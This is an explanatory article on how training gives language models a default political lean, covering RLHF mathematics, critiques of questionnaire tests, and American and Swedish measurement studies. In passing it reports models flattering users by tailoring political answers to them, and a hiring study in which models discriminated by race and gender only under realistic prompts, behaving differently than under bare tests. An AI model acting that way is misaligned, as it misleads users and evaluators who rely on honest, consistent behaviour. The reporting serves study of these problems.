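# Political lean and unrequested sexual content as defaults of language models: evidence, causes and correction

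## What a model's default is and how training sets it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok let people chat with such a model. The models' answers have a recognisable manner, part of which nobody explicitly chose. People often observe that a model trained without special care comes out politically liberal, in the American sense of left of centre, and that it tends toward sexual content.

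The claims that language models lean politically and that they produce unrequested sexual content rest on separate evidence, though people often state them together as one fact about what these systems are like underneath. Researchers have measured the political lean many times, mostly in assistants that went through safety training, the part of training meant to keep a model from producing harmful or offensive output. The evidence on sexual content comes largely from models with light filtering and from companion chatbots, which companies build for friendship, romance or roleplay. It concerns sexual content that the user did not ask for, not whether a model will write an erotic scene on request.

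Some people make the claim about "unaligned" models, meaning models with little or no training on how to behave, and others make it about safety-trained ones. Evidence about one kind does not carry over to the other. If safety training pushes answers to the left, for example, an unaligned model would be less liberal than its safety-trained version, and a survey of ChatGPT's answers would be a poor guide to it. Similarly, developers train their assistants to hold back sexual content, so a chatbot that turns flirtatious because its maker skipped that training is poor evidence about an assistant that received it.

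### Three senses of "default"

A model's default is what it does when nobody has asked for, or trained for, anything particular on the point in question. This definition leaves unclear which stage of training to look at.

The base default is the behaviour of a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Post-training is everything that turns this text predictor into an assistant. The unattended default is the behaviour ordinary post-training produces when the developer pays no attention to the trait in question. For example, a team could collect a hundred thousand judgements about clarity and politeness, never think about taxes or abortion, and still end up with a model that leans politically on both issues. The shipped default is the behaviour customers see when they open the app and type a question, after any deliberate correction by the company.

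Companies generally use "default" to mean the shipped default. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states a commitment to keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". OpenAI works to reach that target, so it is close to the opposite of what a model does when nobody tries to shape its behavior. A company can also change the shipped default by rewriting a policy. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI relaxed its Model Spec, the published document that sets out how its models should behave, to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts, as Fortune (2025) reported that October. That change concerned content that users request.

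The three can differ, so the claim that models are liberal "by default" could be true in one sense and false in another. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions and found that fine-tuning generally increased the liberal lean. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, found that post-training made one open model, Llama 3.1 8B, give neutral answers on the surface but left the partisan structure inside the model intact. Shipped products also differ from one another. In a Washington Post test covered by The Decoder, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, though it still leaned left more often than right.

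### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. The developer shows the model a passage, has it assign probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and adjusts its internal numbers so that the actual next piece gets a higher probability. Repeating this over trillions of pieces produces the base model. If the model is given the first half of an angry letter about a bypass, it will write the second half in the same voice. If it is given a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions because the passage looked like an exam paper. A base model therefore has a range of likely continuations on a topic like rent control rather than a single opinion, and the opening words strongly influence which one it produces.

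The developer then fine-tunes the model on example answers. People, or now often another model, write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developer continues the same next-word training on those responses. The model learns to follow a question with an answer, and it picks up the register of the examples.

Good answers are hard to write but easier to recognise, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives as a main reason why the next stage works so well. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better, perhaps on a five-point scale from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. Developers usually reduce this rating to a winner and a loser. The winner need not be correct, since it only has to be better than the other answer. Companies pay professional raters for many of these judgements and collect others from ordinary users,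 through thumbs-up buttons or by showing two replies and asking for a choice. The recorded judgements are called preference data.

Lambert lists several rater preferences that pass easily into the finished model, including preferences for answers that agree with the user or flatter them, long answers, certain formatting, and answers that begin well. The developer's instructions to raters don't cover many of these. A political preference could enter the model the same way without anyone having written it down. Outsiders can seldom check whether one did because, according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

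The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to score each winning answer above the one it beat. Developers use a reward model because it can score answers that no person has read, on subjects that no rater saw. As a result, a preference it learned from medical questions may also determine how it scores answers about immigration.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its name from the stage in which the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common variant replaces the human rater with an AI model that judges according to instructions. This costs much less, and Lambert reports that many teams new to the method skip human data entirely. The leading companies have not disclosed how they now combine human and AI feedback. With AI feedback, the judging model's leanings enter the training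 in place of the human raters' leanings.

The last layer, the system prompt, involves no training. It is a block of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's system prompt to include instructions to avoid unsolicited political opinions and use neutral terminology. A researcher who tests the same model through a programming interface, without the app's system prompt, may be measuring behavior that ordinary users never see.

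### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Left to chase reward alone, a model can drift into odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from where it started. Training aims to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ old model)

The second term is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the old one. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers that the new model gives. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, so lowering it allows the new model to move further from the old one to increase reward.

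This problem has an exact solution. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on fitting answers to individual users, contains a short derivation and credits the result to work by Rafailov and colleagues from 2023. The idea is simple. At the best possible balance, nothing can be gained by shifting a little probability from one answer to another. So the reward of an answer, minus β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, must come to the same figure for every answer to a given prompt. Rearranging gives

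new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists have long used the same expression under the name of the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

For example, the old model might give two answers to a question about rent control, each half the time, with one framed slightly to the left of the other. If the reward model scores the left-framed answer 0.5 higher and β is 0.5, the exponent is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and exp(1) is about 2.72. The odds of the left-framed answer then rise from 1:1 to 2.72:1, so the new model gives it about 73% of the time.

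The usual kind of reward model relates score gaps to choices through a logistic curve, so a gap of 0.5 means that raters pick the favoured answer about 62 times in 100. A rater might not notice having such a mild preference. Training would reproduce this preference exactly at β = 1. When β is below 1, training exaggerates the preference, because the formula raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β.

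| β (reward gap 0.5 throughout) | Odds multiply by | An answer that began at 50% | An answer that began at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 7.39 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |

Repeating the training has a similar effect. Lambert mentions that Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. If each round of training starts from the model that the last one produced, and the same gap persists at β = 0.5, the model gives the favoured answer 73% of the time after the first round, 88% after the second and 95% after the third.

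The last column of the table matters for both halves of the claim because reward multiplies the probability that the old model gave each answer. An answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever its score, so the text that the base model learned from determines which answers are possible. A bad score shrinks an answer's probability, possibly to almost nothing, but never to zero. A developer who penalises sexual replies therefore makes them rare but, at least in the formula, still possible.

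Real training runs only approach this ideal solution, and some stop well short of it. The reward also applies to whole answers, so a reward gap of 0.5 between two replies on rent control may have nothing to do with what they say about rent control. The left-framed reply may have scored higher because it was gentler in tone or longer. If gentleness and left framing tend to occur together in the text the model learned from, rewarding gentleness will also make left framing more likely. Under a broader explanation of the political lean, post-training selects a whole character, or persona, with its politics as well as its manners.

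### What an insider believes

Outsiders can test shipped products, and base models when a company releases them. The popular claim is usually about the unattended default, which is the hardest to observe because large companies seldom release a model without having taken some care over its politics. People who work inside the companies are best placed to know what that default is, and one of them has given an opinion.

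In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen résumés that were identical except for signals of race and gender. With bare prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added realistic detail, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. Where there was bias, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. This shows that a model can behave differently under a bare test prompt than in use, which makes it harder to infer a default from a questionnaire. The study measured bias in hiring decisions, not political lean.

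In an online discussion of the paper, one participant suggested that a bias in this direction might suit the companies well. An Anthropic researcher disagreed, believing that frontier models end up "pretty woke" without special attention to politics and that the large majority of developers' interventions push them the other way. The researcher cited the criticism that some companies, Google above all, had received for left-leaning output, an impression that public models lean left less than they would without intervention, and a political climate hostile to "woke" AI. The researcher guessed that models lean left because educated people on the internet tend to, and a model trained to write like an educated person takes on their views. Someone else in the discussion replied that this was probably not the only cause, since other traits promoted in post-training, such as harmlessness, are probably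 also associated with left-leaning text.

If the researcher is right about the interventions, measurements of shipped products understate the unattended default, because they are taken after developers have already reduced the lean. But the researcher offered the comment as a belief and said at the outset that specific evidence was hard to cite. The researcher also said that all of it could be wrong and asked that nobody cite it as "strong evidence about what Anthropic does". A colleague in the field had just disagreed with a related claim about how much effort the companies put into race and gender bias, to the researcher's surprise. The comment is best treated as a hypothesis from someone with a better view than most, and it can be tested, at least in part, by comparing models before and after post-training.

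### Why a base model is not a clean baseline

Base models already show some assistant behaviour, so comparing a base model with an assistant does not isolate the effect of post-training.

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and to the chat models built on them. The base models refused 48% of the time on average, although models were commonly thought to learn refusal only in post-training. The chat models refused 90% of the time, and both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests. The exact rates deserve little weight because the models were small even for 2024, with at most nine billion parameters, and the researchers counted refusals by stock opening phrases such as "I cannot". The researchers gave a similar caution, noting that small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output considerably.

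A text predictor could learn to refuse from other chatbots' answers in its training text. Two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, date from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and their training text may well have contained its answers. The developer's preparation of the text can also teach refusal, in effect giving a "base" model some of its post-training early. In the discussion that followed, a commenter pointed out that Google had filtered Gemma 2's training text to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances", and that the successor to Qwen 1.5 learned partly from text written by earlier Qwen models.

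Contamination cannot fully explain these refusals. LLaMA 1, the third model, was trained on web text gathered before ChatGPT existed, and it still refused about half of the harmful requests, in short, blunt sentences unlike a chatbot's lectures. Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public and well-documented collection of text, refused 13%. When the tester preceded the requests with a few lines describing a polite and helpful AI assistant, Pythia's refusal rate rose to 100%, although many of those replies were only claims not to understand or not to be able to comply. Human assistants in ordinary writing sometimes refuse to do terrible things, and a model that predicts text well will reflect that once the word "assistant" appears.

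The same two problems affect any attempt to measure a base model's political lean or its tendency to introduce sexual content unprompted. First, the result depends on the format of the prompt. A prompt laid out as a conversation with a courteous assistant draws on a different part of the training text from one laid out as a forum thread or a romance novel. Second, the result depends on when the model was trained. A recent base model's training text may include many chatbot answers to political questions and many polite refusals to write erotica. Subtracting the base model's behaviour from the finished assistant's would then underestimate the effect of assistant training, because part of that effect is already in the baseline.

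## What counts as a political lean and how large it is now

A model has a political lean if its answers consistently tilt towards one side of a political divide, under a stated measure. A single left-wing answer about rent control does not establish a lean, because the model might answer the other way if someone reworded the question. The researcher also has to name the divide. Supporting tax-funded health care for everyone places an American politician on the left, while in Sweden politicians of every major party accept such a system. The choice of measure also affects the result. In 2026, OpenAI's models came out well to the left on one test and mostly balanced on another.

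*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) defines an issue bias as a consistent tendency to express a particular stance on a particular issue. A model leans politically when most of its issue biases fall on the same side. A model that argued for closed borders and a wealth tax would have two strong issue biases but perhaps no lean, and averaging the two would make it look as if it had no position on either. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a single left–right score is not enough to describe a model. In its audit, closed models, which companies offer only as a service, scored markedly higher on cultural progressivism than models anyone can download.

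### Hard cases for the definition

An accurate answer can look like a political lean. More Democrats than Republicans accept that human activity is warming the climate, but the evidence supports it, so a test that counted the statement as left-wing would penalise accuracy. To find a lean, a tester would need to check whether the model is equally frank about findings that are awkward for parts of the left, such as nuclear power's lower death rate than coal's. The tester would also check whether the model goes beyond the science to recommend a policy such as a carbon tax. That would be taking a side, because whether to introduce the tax depends on how people weigh its costs against its benefits.

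A model also errs when it stays neutral on a question with a clear answer. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political economist Andrew Hall recalls that in February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left it to each person to decide. Hall wants models to set out the competing views when a question depends on values and to state the answer when the evidence is overwhelming. He admits that telling the two kinds of question apart is very difficult.

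No finding settles whether a state should execute murderers, so an answer that argues only one side counts towards a political lean even if every factual statement in it is true. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes such an answer from one of Alibaba's models. The model favoured abolition because the death penalty gives people no second chance, and it mentioned neither the victims' families nor deterrence. A balanced answer avoids this lean, although Hall points out that neutrality tends to favour the status quo.

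A model shows a political lean if it writes a rousing speech for a wealth tax but a weak one against it. A user who asks for a speech against the tax should get a right-wing speech, so that speech alone is not evidence of a lean. Developers now test their models with paired requests like these.

Some models also adapt their political answers to the user. A model might give left-wing answers to someone who mentions a union meeting and right-wing answers to someone who mentions a gun club. This flattery may produce no lean across all users, but a tester who posed only as a union member would report one. Researchers usually deal with this by telling the model nothing about the user, so their results describe answers to new users better than answers to regular users whose views the model may have picked up on.

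Refusals need separate treatment because a refusal by itself leans neither left nor right. A researcher who scored every refusal as neutral would miss the lean of a model that wrote for one party but refused to write for the other.

### The case against questionnaires

The easiest way to measure a lean is to give the model a political quiz. Researchers most often use the Political Compass, an online test of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent chooses one of four answers, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, with no neutral option. The test converts the answers into a position on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

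In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) had eight models agree or disagree with each proposition. Their score amounts to the share of right-wing propositions a model accepts minus the share of left-wing ones, so a model that accepts every left-wing proposition and no right-wing one scores −1. All eight models scored as economically left and socially libertarian. Economic scores ranged from −0.57 for a DeepSeek coding model to −0.92 for Llama 3.3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

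There are good reasons not to take a model's Political Compass score literally. When Löhr and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the test in Czech, its economic score was 0.49 further right than in English, more than half the distance from its English score to the centre. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) raised a more basic objection in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* They found 12 earlier studies that had given the Compass to language models, ten of which pressed the model to pick one of the four options. If a model takes a side only when pressed, they argued, its answer is weak evidence of what it does by default.

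The researchers tested this by presenting the options to ten models without pressing them to choose one. Four of the ten, including three of the four GPT models, never gave an answer that the test could score, and even the most compliant model gave unscorable answers to about a quarter of the propositions. The researchers then read 100 of the unscorable answers. In 95 the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, in 63 it argued both sides, and in 22 it argued for one side. At least 17 answers therefore combined a disclaimer with a one-sided argument, so a model's statement that it has no opinions is poor evidence that it has no lean.

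Small changes of wording also moved the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, moved it from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) on the two axes, which run from −10 to +10. The largest such shifts exceeded the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model write blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance. On about a third of the propositions, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. No proposition changed in the opposite direction, which suggests that the quiz format had encouraged the models to agree. About two-thirds of the changes that affected the economic axis were towards the right, so the quiz had probably exaggerated these two models' economic lean.

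The direction of the lean did not change, as both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Compass partly because David Rozado found models leaning the same way on many different questionnaires. That is a weak defence, because questionnaires that share a format can share its faults. Free text is better evidence, because the models are not forced to choose an option. For *IssueBench*, Röttger and colleagues collected 3,916 ways in which real users had asked chatbots for writing help, such as "write a blog about", and combined them with 212 political issues. On the 20 issues for which they compared models with American voters, all eight models, which date from 2024, wrote texts much closer to Democratic than to Republican opinion.

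The objection applies more strongly to exact scores and rankings of models, since rewording a question can change a model's score by more than the gap between two models. Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to limit each claim to a particular kind of use and to test how well it holds up under rewording.

### Who grades the free text

One difficulty with free text is that it has to be read and classified. *IssueBench* used a Llama model to sort each text into one of five classes, from only arguments in favour to only arguments against, with a sixth class for refusals. On 500 texts that two people had graded, the Llama model often confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook support for opposition. GPT-4o mini, one of the models tested, took the same stance in at least half its texts on 180 of the 212 issues. That stance was neutral on 69 issues and for or against on 111.

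Judging whether a text is left-wing or right-wing is harder than judging whether it supports a named proposal. When Sakhawat and colleagues had models classify news articles, the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Hall and two colleagues found that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of American readers. A grader that misjudges where the political centre is could overstate or understate a lean, and testing more texts would not correct the error.

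### What American readers perceive

Hall and the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer avoided this problem by asking Americans to judge the slant of models' answers. They put 30 contested political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed people the anonymous answers in pairs. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) contains 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people.

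Harrison reports that readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. The Democratic ratings are stronger evidence of a slant, because Democrats had less reason to complain about answers that favoured their own side. Readers saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in models from Musk's company xAI. Their ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models did not differ reliably from neutral. In a later round, which covered models released by late summer 2025, readers rated Grok the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left slant. Democrats saw less slant than Republicans did but still found it in three of the five models for which Hall compares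 the parties.

The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. Readers then perceived less slant, Republicans especially, and trusted the answers more. A short instruction can reduce the lean, but the lean is still the model's default because most users never give that instruction. The neutral answers also used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", so readers may have responded to the cautious tone as well as to any fairer treatment of the arguments.

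Perceived slant is the right measure for a company that wants the trust of both parties. It cannot show whether an answer is correct, which is why Hall, quoted by Harrison, calls neutrality "not a panacea". It also takes the American public as its reference point, so readers in Stockholm might rate the same answers differently. In a reply to OpenAI, reported in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, the researchers said they were measuring how users perceive the default slant in practice, not what the companies intend.

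### The Washington Post's test of June 2026

The Washington Post tested more recent models by recording which side's arguments each answer contained. Its reporter Kevin Schaul used questions that researchers had designed, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The figures below are from The Decoder.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
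|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once. It supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, and like DeepSeek's model, it argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have favoured for decades. Claude gave both sides in 57% of its answers, and Gemini did so in 93%. Arya's result is perhaps the most surprising. The right-wing platform Gab advertises the model as built on conservative principles, but Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

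These percentages are all consistent with a set of 30 questions. If that was the number, a single answer moved a model's score by about three points, and the small gap between Claude and Grok means little. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* adds that the Post used the companies' programming interfaces, without personalisation, and limited answers to 30 words. Thirty words leave little room for a second argument, so the limit probably raised the number of one-sided answers. Such answers were still avoidable, since Gemini worked under the same limit. The limit also would not explain why one-sided answers were left-wing much more often than right-wing.

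The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a balanced answer would misrepresent the facts. This is a fair criticism of the scoring on those questions, but it applies less to taxes, health insurance and the death penalty, where the disagreement is largely about values. Gemini's balance was also odd in one case, as it was the only model to offer an argument for the United States conquering new territory.

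Political pressure on the companies had apparently changed their chatbots little. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed noticeably in response to the shift in Washington.

### The Swedish election study

A large study of the 2026 Swedish election seems at first to contradict the American results. Chalmers University of Technology announced it in October under the title *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), with Grok as the exception. The study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), adapted the *IssueBench* method to Swedish. It combined 77 writing tasks with 107 policy proposals, of which 97 came from popular online voting guides and ten were added by the researchers. Each combination had neutral, positive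 and negative versions, for a total of 148,302 prompts across six models.

A text scored +2 if it gave only arguments for the proposal, 0 if it was balanced and −2 if it gave only arguments against. Texts that mostly favoured one side scored +1 or −1. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for example, Grok produced 11 texts at +2, one at +1, 25 at 0, 17 at −1 and 20 at −2, for an average of −0.46 excluding three refusals. The researchers then measured how far each model's scores were from the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, which the voting guides code as −2, −1, +1 or +2.

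The centre-left Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, at average distances between 1.45 and 1.52. The centre-right Moderates were practically as close to Grok. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no model was reliably closer to one party than to another. Bruinsma said in the university's announcement that the models tend to land near the centre of Swedish politics and cannot be said to support any party.

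The study is weaker evidence of neutrality than that suggests. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's views. It would therefore appear closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever their direction. This may particularly affect the result for OpenAI's model, which wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals.

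The wording of the prompts also matters. One neutral prompt asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites arguments in favour. Under neutral wording, no model mostly argued against any of the 107 proposals. Apart from Grok, the models scored +0.83 on average for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals point in opposite political directions. A model that tends to support whatever proposal it receives will look about equally distant from left and right. Bruinsma and colleagues caution that support for a proposal as written does not measure left–right position. Another model did the grading, and they had not finished checking it against human judgement.

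The contrast between Grok and the other models is more reliable because all six received the same prompts. Grok scored +1.22 for requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, against an average of −0.03 for the others. It also favoured deporting dual citizens and banning burqas in public more than the others did. On gender, it leaned conservative whether the proposal was progressive or conservative, scoring −0.46 on a third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. The Post used a different method and found a similar lean, with Grok taking an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, in line with Musk's public views.

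The models complied in 83% to 93% of cases when a prompt openly asked them to support a proposal, and in 97% to 99% when it asked them to oppose one. So they can write for either side of Sweden's debates, whatever their default.

### Why the results differ

OpenAI's models were the most left-leaning in both American tests and wrote the most balanced texts in the Swedish one.

| Company | Slant that American readers perceived, 2025 | Left-only answers in the Post's test, 2026 | Swedish proposals with mostly balanced texts, of 107 |
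|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strongest left slant | 80% | 77 |
| xAI | Second-strongest left slant | 40% | 9 |
| DeepSeek | Not reliably different from neutral | 70% | 11 |
| Google | Not reliably different from neutral | 7% | 43 |

The companies' models changed between tests, which explains some of the difference in results. It cannot explain all of it, because the Post and the Swedish researchers both tested Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro within a few months of each other.

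The political centre differs between the countries. The same support for public health care and fairly high taxes places a model with the Democrats in the United States but near the middle in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues favour this explanation and note that a similar method placed every model closer to the Democrats in the United States. The comparison is imperfect because the American study used older models and gave them bare topics such as "capitalism", while the Swedish study gave them whole proposals.

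The tasks differ as well. A model answering a direct question in 30 words must choose which argument to put first, and its default shows most clearly in that choice. A model drafting a press release on a given proposal gets much of its direction from the user. The same model could therefore lean left on the first task and follow instructions on the second.

Each method measures something different. Readers' ratings show how Americans perceive an answer, the Post's count shows which arguments are missing, and the Swedish distances show how closely answers agree with party programmes. This may be why DeepSeek's models seemed neutral to readers in 2025 but gave one-sided arguments in 2026, although a change of model could also explain the difference.

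The evidence indicates that in mid-2026, when people in the United States asked about contested questions of values, most leading chatbots gave only the left's arguments far more often than only the right's. The size of the tilt ranged from 7% to 80% across companies in the same test, so no single figure describes language models in general. The Swedish results do not overturn this finding, but they show that a model that leans left in one country or task does not necessarily do so in another.

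### The positions that models will not argue

A model's default position doesn't show how far the model will move from it on request. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) measured that range for 27 models from eight companies. It uses the idea of the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable to express at a given time. Each model wrote a short essay on every Political Compass proposition, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how strongly the essay agreed or disagreed with it. The models then wrote the essays again in eight extreme roles, such as an economically right-wing authoritarian. The most extreme positions a model reached marked the edge of its window, and the paper gives the window's size as a share of the whole chart.

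Most models were economically left and socially liberal by default, and could go further in that direction when a role required it. Few produced left-wing or right-wing authoritarian views, or views that combined free markets with social liberalism. This uneven range is also a political lean, and testing only default answers would not reveal it.

The width of a model's window and its default position varied separately. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the widest window, at 67.5% of the chart, although its default was well to the left, at −5.1 on the economic axis. DeepSeek-R1's default was near the centre, and its window covered only 1.3% of the chart. The usual measure would rate DeepSeek-R1 as more neutral, but Gemini would have been much more useful to someone who wanted to read the strongest case for an unfamiliar view. Newer models tended to have wider windows and defaults further to the left.

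Two Claude models have default scores that are identical to the decimal, which looks like a copying error, so individual rows of the results deserve caution. A narrow window may result from safety training that blocks a view or from the model playing the role badly. The Swedish models readily argued either side of proposals that came almost entirely from mainstream voting guides, defending one policy at a time. This suggests that the limits apply mainly to extreme positions.

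## At which stage of training the political lean appears

An assistant that leans left may have inherited the lean from the text that its base model learned to predict, in which case post-training only made it easier to see. Or post-training may have added the lean, through the example answers and preferences that the developer collected. If the lean was inherited, the base model should already favour left-wing positions about as much as the assistant does. If post-training added it, the base model should be neutral, or at least further right than the assistant.

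The obvious test is to put the same political questions to a base model and to the assistant trained from it. Researchers who did this mostly found the base model nearer the centre, which seems to suggest that post-training causes the lean. But base models are bad at answering questions, and a model that answers badly also scores near the centre.

### The comparison of 2023

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center opinion polls to compare the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of Americans as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. The models are long out of date, but much of the later research copied the method.

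The researchers read off the probability that a model gave to each answer. Pew's answers usually run in order, so a fair comparison should treat "a great deal" as closer to "a fair amount" than to "nothing". The Wasserstein distance does this. It is the least work needed to turn one set of answers into the other, where work means the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move. The similarity score for a question is

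1 − Wasserstein distance ÷ (number of answers − 1)

and the researchers averaged it over all the questions. The divisor is the largest possible distance, which occurs when one side always picks the first answer and the other always picks the last. A score of 1 therefore means identical answers and 0 means opposite ones.

Suppose a survey asks how much the government should do about some problem, with four answers from "a great deal" to "nothing". Among liberals, 70% choose the first answer, 20% the second, 10% the third and nobody the fourth. Moderates split 30, 20, 30 and 20, and conservatives 10, 10, 20 and 60. A model that answers at random gives each answer 25%. To match the liberals, it must move 25% from the fourth answer to the third, 40% from the third to the second and 45% from the second to the first. These moves total 1.10 steps, so the similarity is 1 − 1.10 / 3 = 0.63.

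| Model | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every answer 25% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Always answers "a great deal" | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

On the real questions, the average demographic group scored 0.949 against the whole population, and even the least typical group scored 0.865. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.791, and its text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, scored 0.700. The base models were closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics, while the models tuned on human feedback had shifted towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. The paper uses the word "moderate" for the ideological group closest to the base models, although accounts of the study often say that these models leaned conservative, and Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* summarises it similarly.

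The tuned model was also far more certain. It often put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, like the model in the table's bottom row, so it resembled a typical liberal more than the range of opinion among liberals. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model than davinci, so some of the difference between them could come from the base rather than the tuning.

### Why guessing looks like moderation

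The table's top row suggests a deeper problem, which is that a model that has learned nothing about politics and gives every answer equal probability is classified as moderate. This happens because moderates happen to be the most evenly divided group in the example.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which asks about facts such as a person's sex, health insurance and whether they gave birth in the past year. Americans split almost evenly on the question about sex and overwhelmingly answer "no" to the one about birth, but the base models' answers hardly reflected that difference. Their answers depended on how the researchers ordered and labelled the options, and small models in particular favoured whichever option was labelled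 A. When the researchers averaged over different orderings, base models of every size gave nearly equal probability to every answer.

On the Pew questions, the researchers found that moderates gave the most evenly spread answers of any ideological group. Among income groups, people on low incomes did, and among religious groups, Protestants and Catholics did. Santurkar and colleagues had found these same groups closest to the base models, so the match probably reflects how evenly the groups' answers are spread more than anything about the models.

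Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberals after RLHF could also be an artefact of answer order, though this is less certain. Three large post-trained models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models, departed from the pattern until the researchers corrected for order. Answer order cannot explain the lean of assistants that write free text, where there are no options to order. The study does undermine the idea that a base model's survey answers reveal any politics, moderate or otherwise.

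Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, ran into the same difficulty with a different method. He gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chat models, ten times each. Most of the tests placed the models left of centre. On the Political Compass, they averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one. The Nolan Test, for reasons he could not explain, placed most of them in the centre. He then gave the questionnaires to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, which scored close to the centre, but also close to what random answers would produce.

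About 42% of the base models' responses were unusable, compared with 11% for the chat models. Rozado could not rely on the rest either. He used GPT-3.5 to match each response to one of the allowed answers, and when he checked a sample himself, he agreed with its matches 93% of the time for chat models but only 56% of the time for base models. He calls the base results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive".

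Random answers can make a base model's political lean look smaller than it is. Suppose the model's meaningful answers would average −4 on the economic axis, but it gives a meaningful answer only a quarter of the time and otherwise picks at random. Random picks average about zero, so the model scores about −1. If post-training then raises the share of meaningful answers to 95% without changing their political content, the score becomes about −3.8, and the lean appears to have almost quadrupled.

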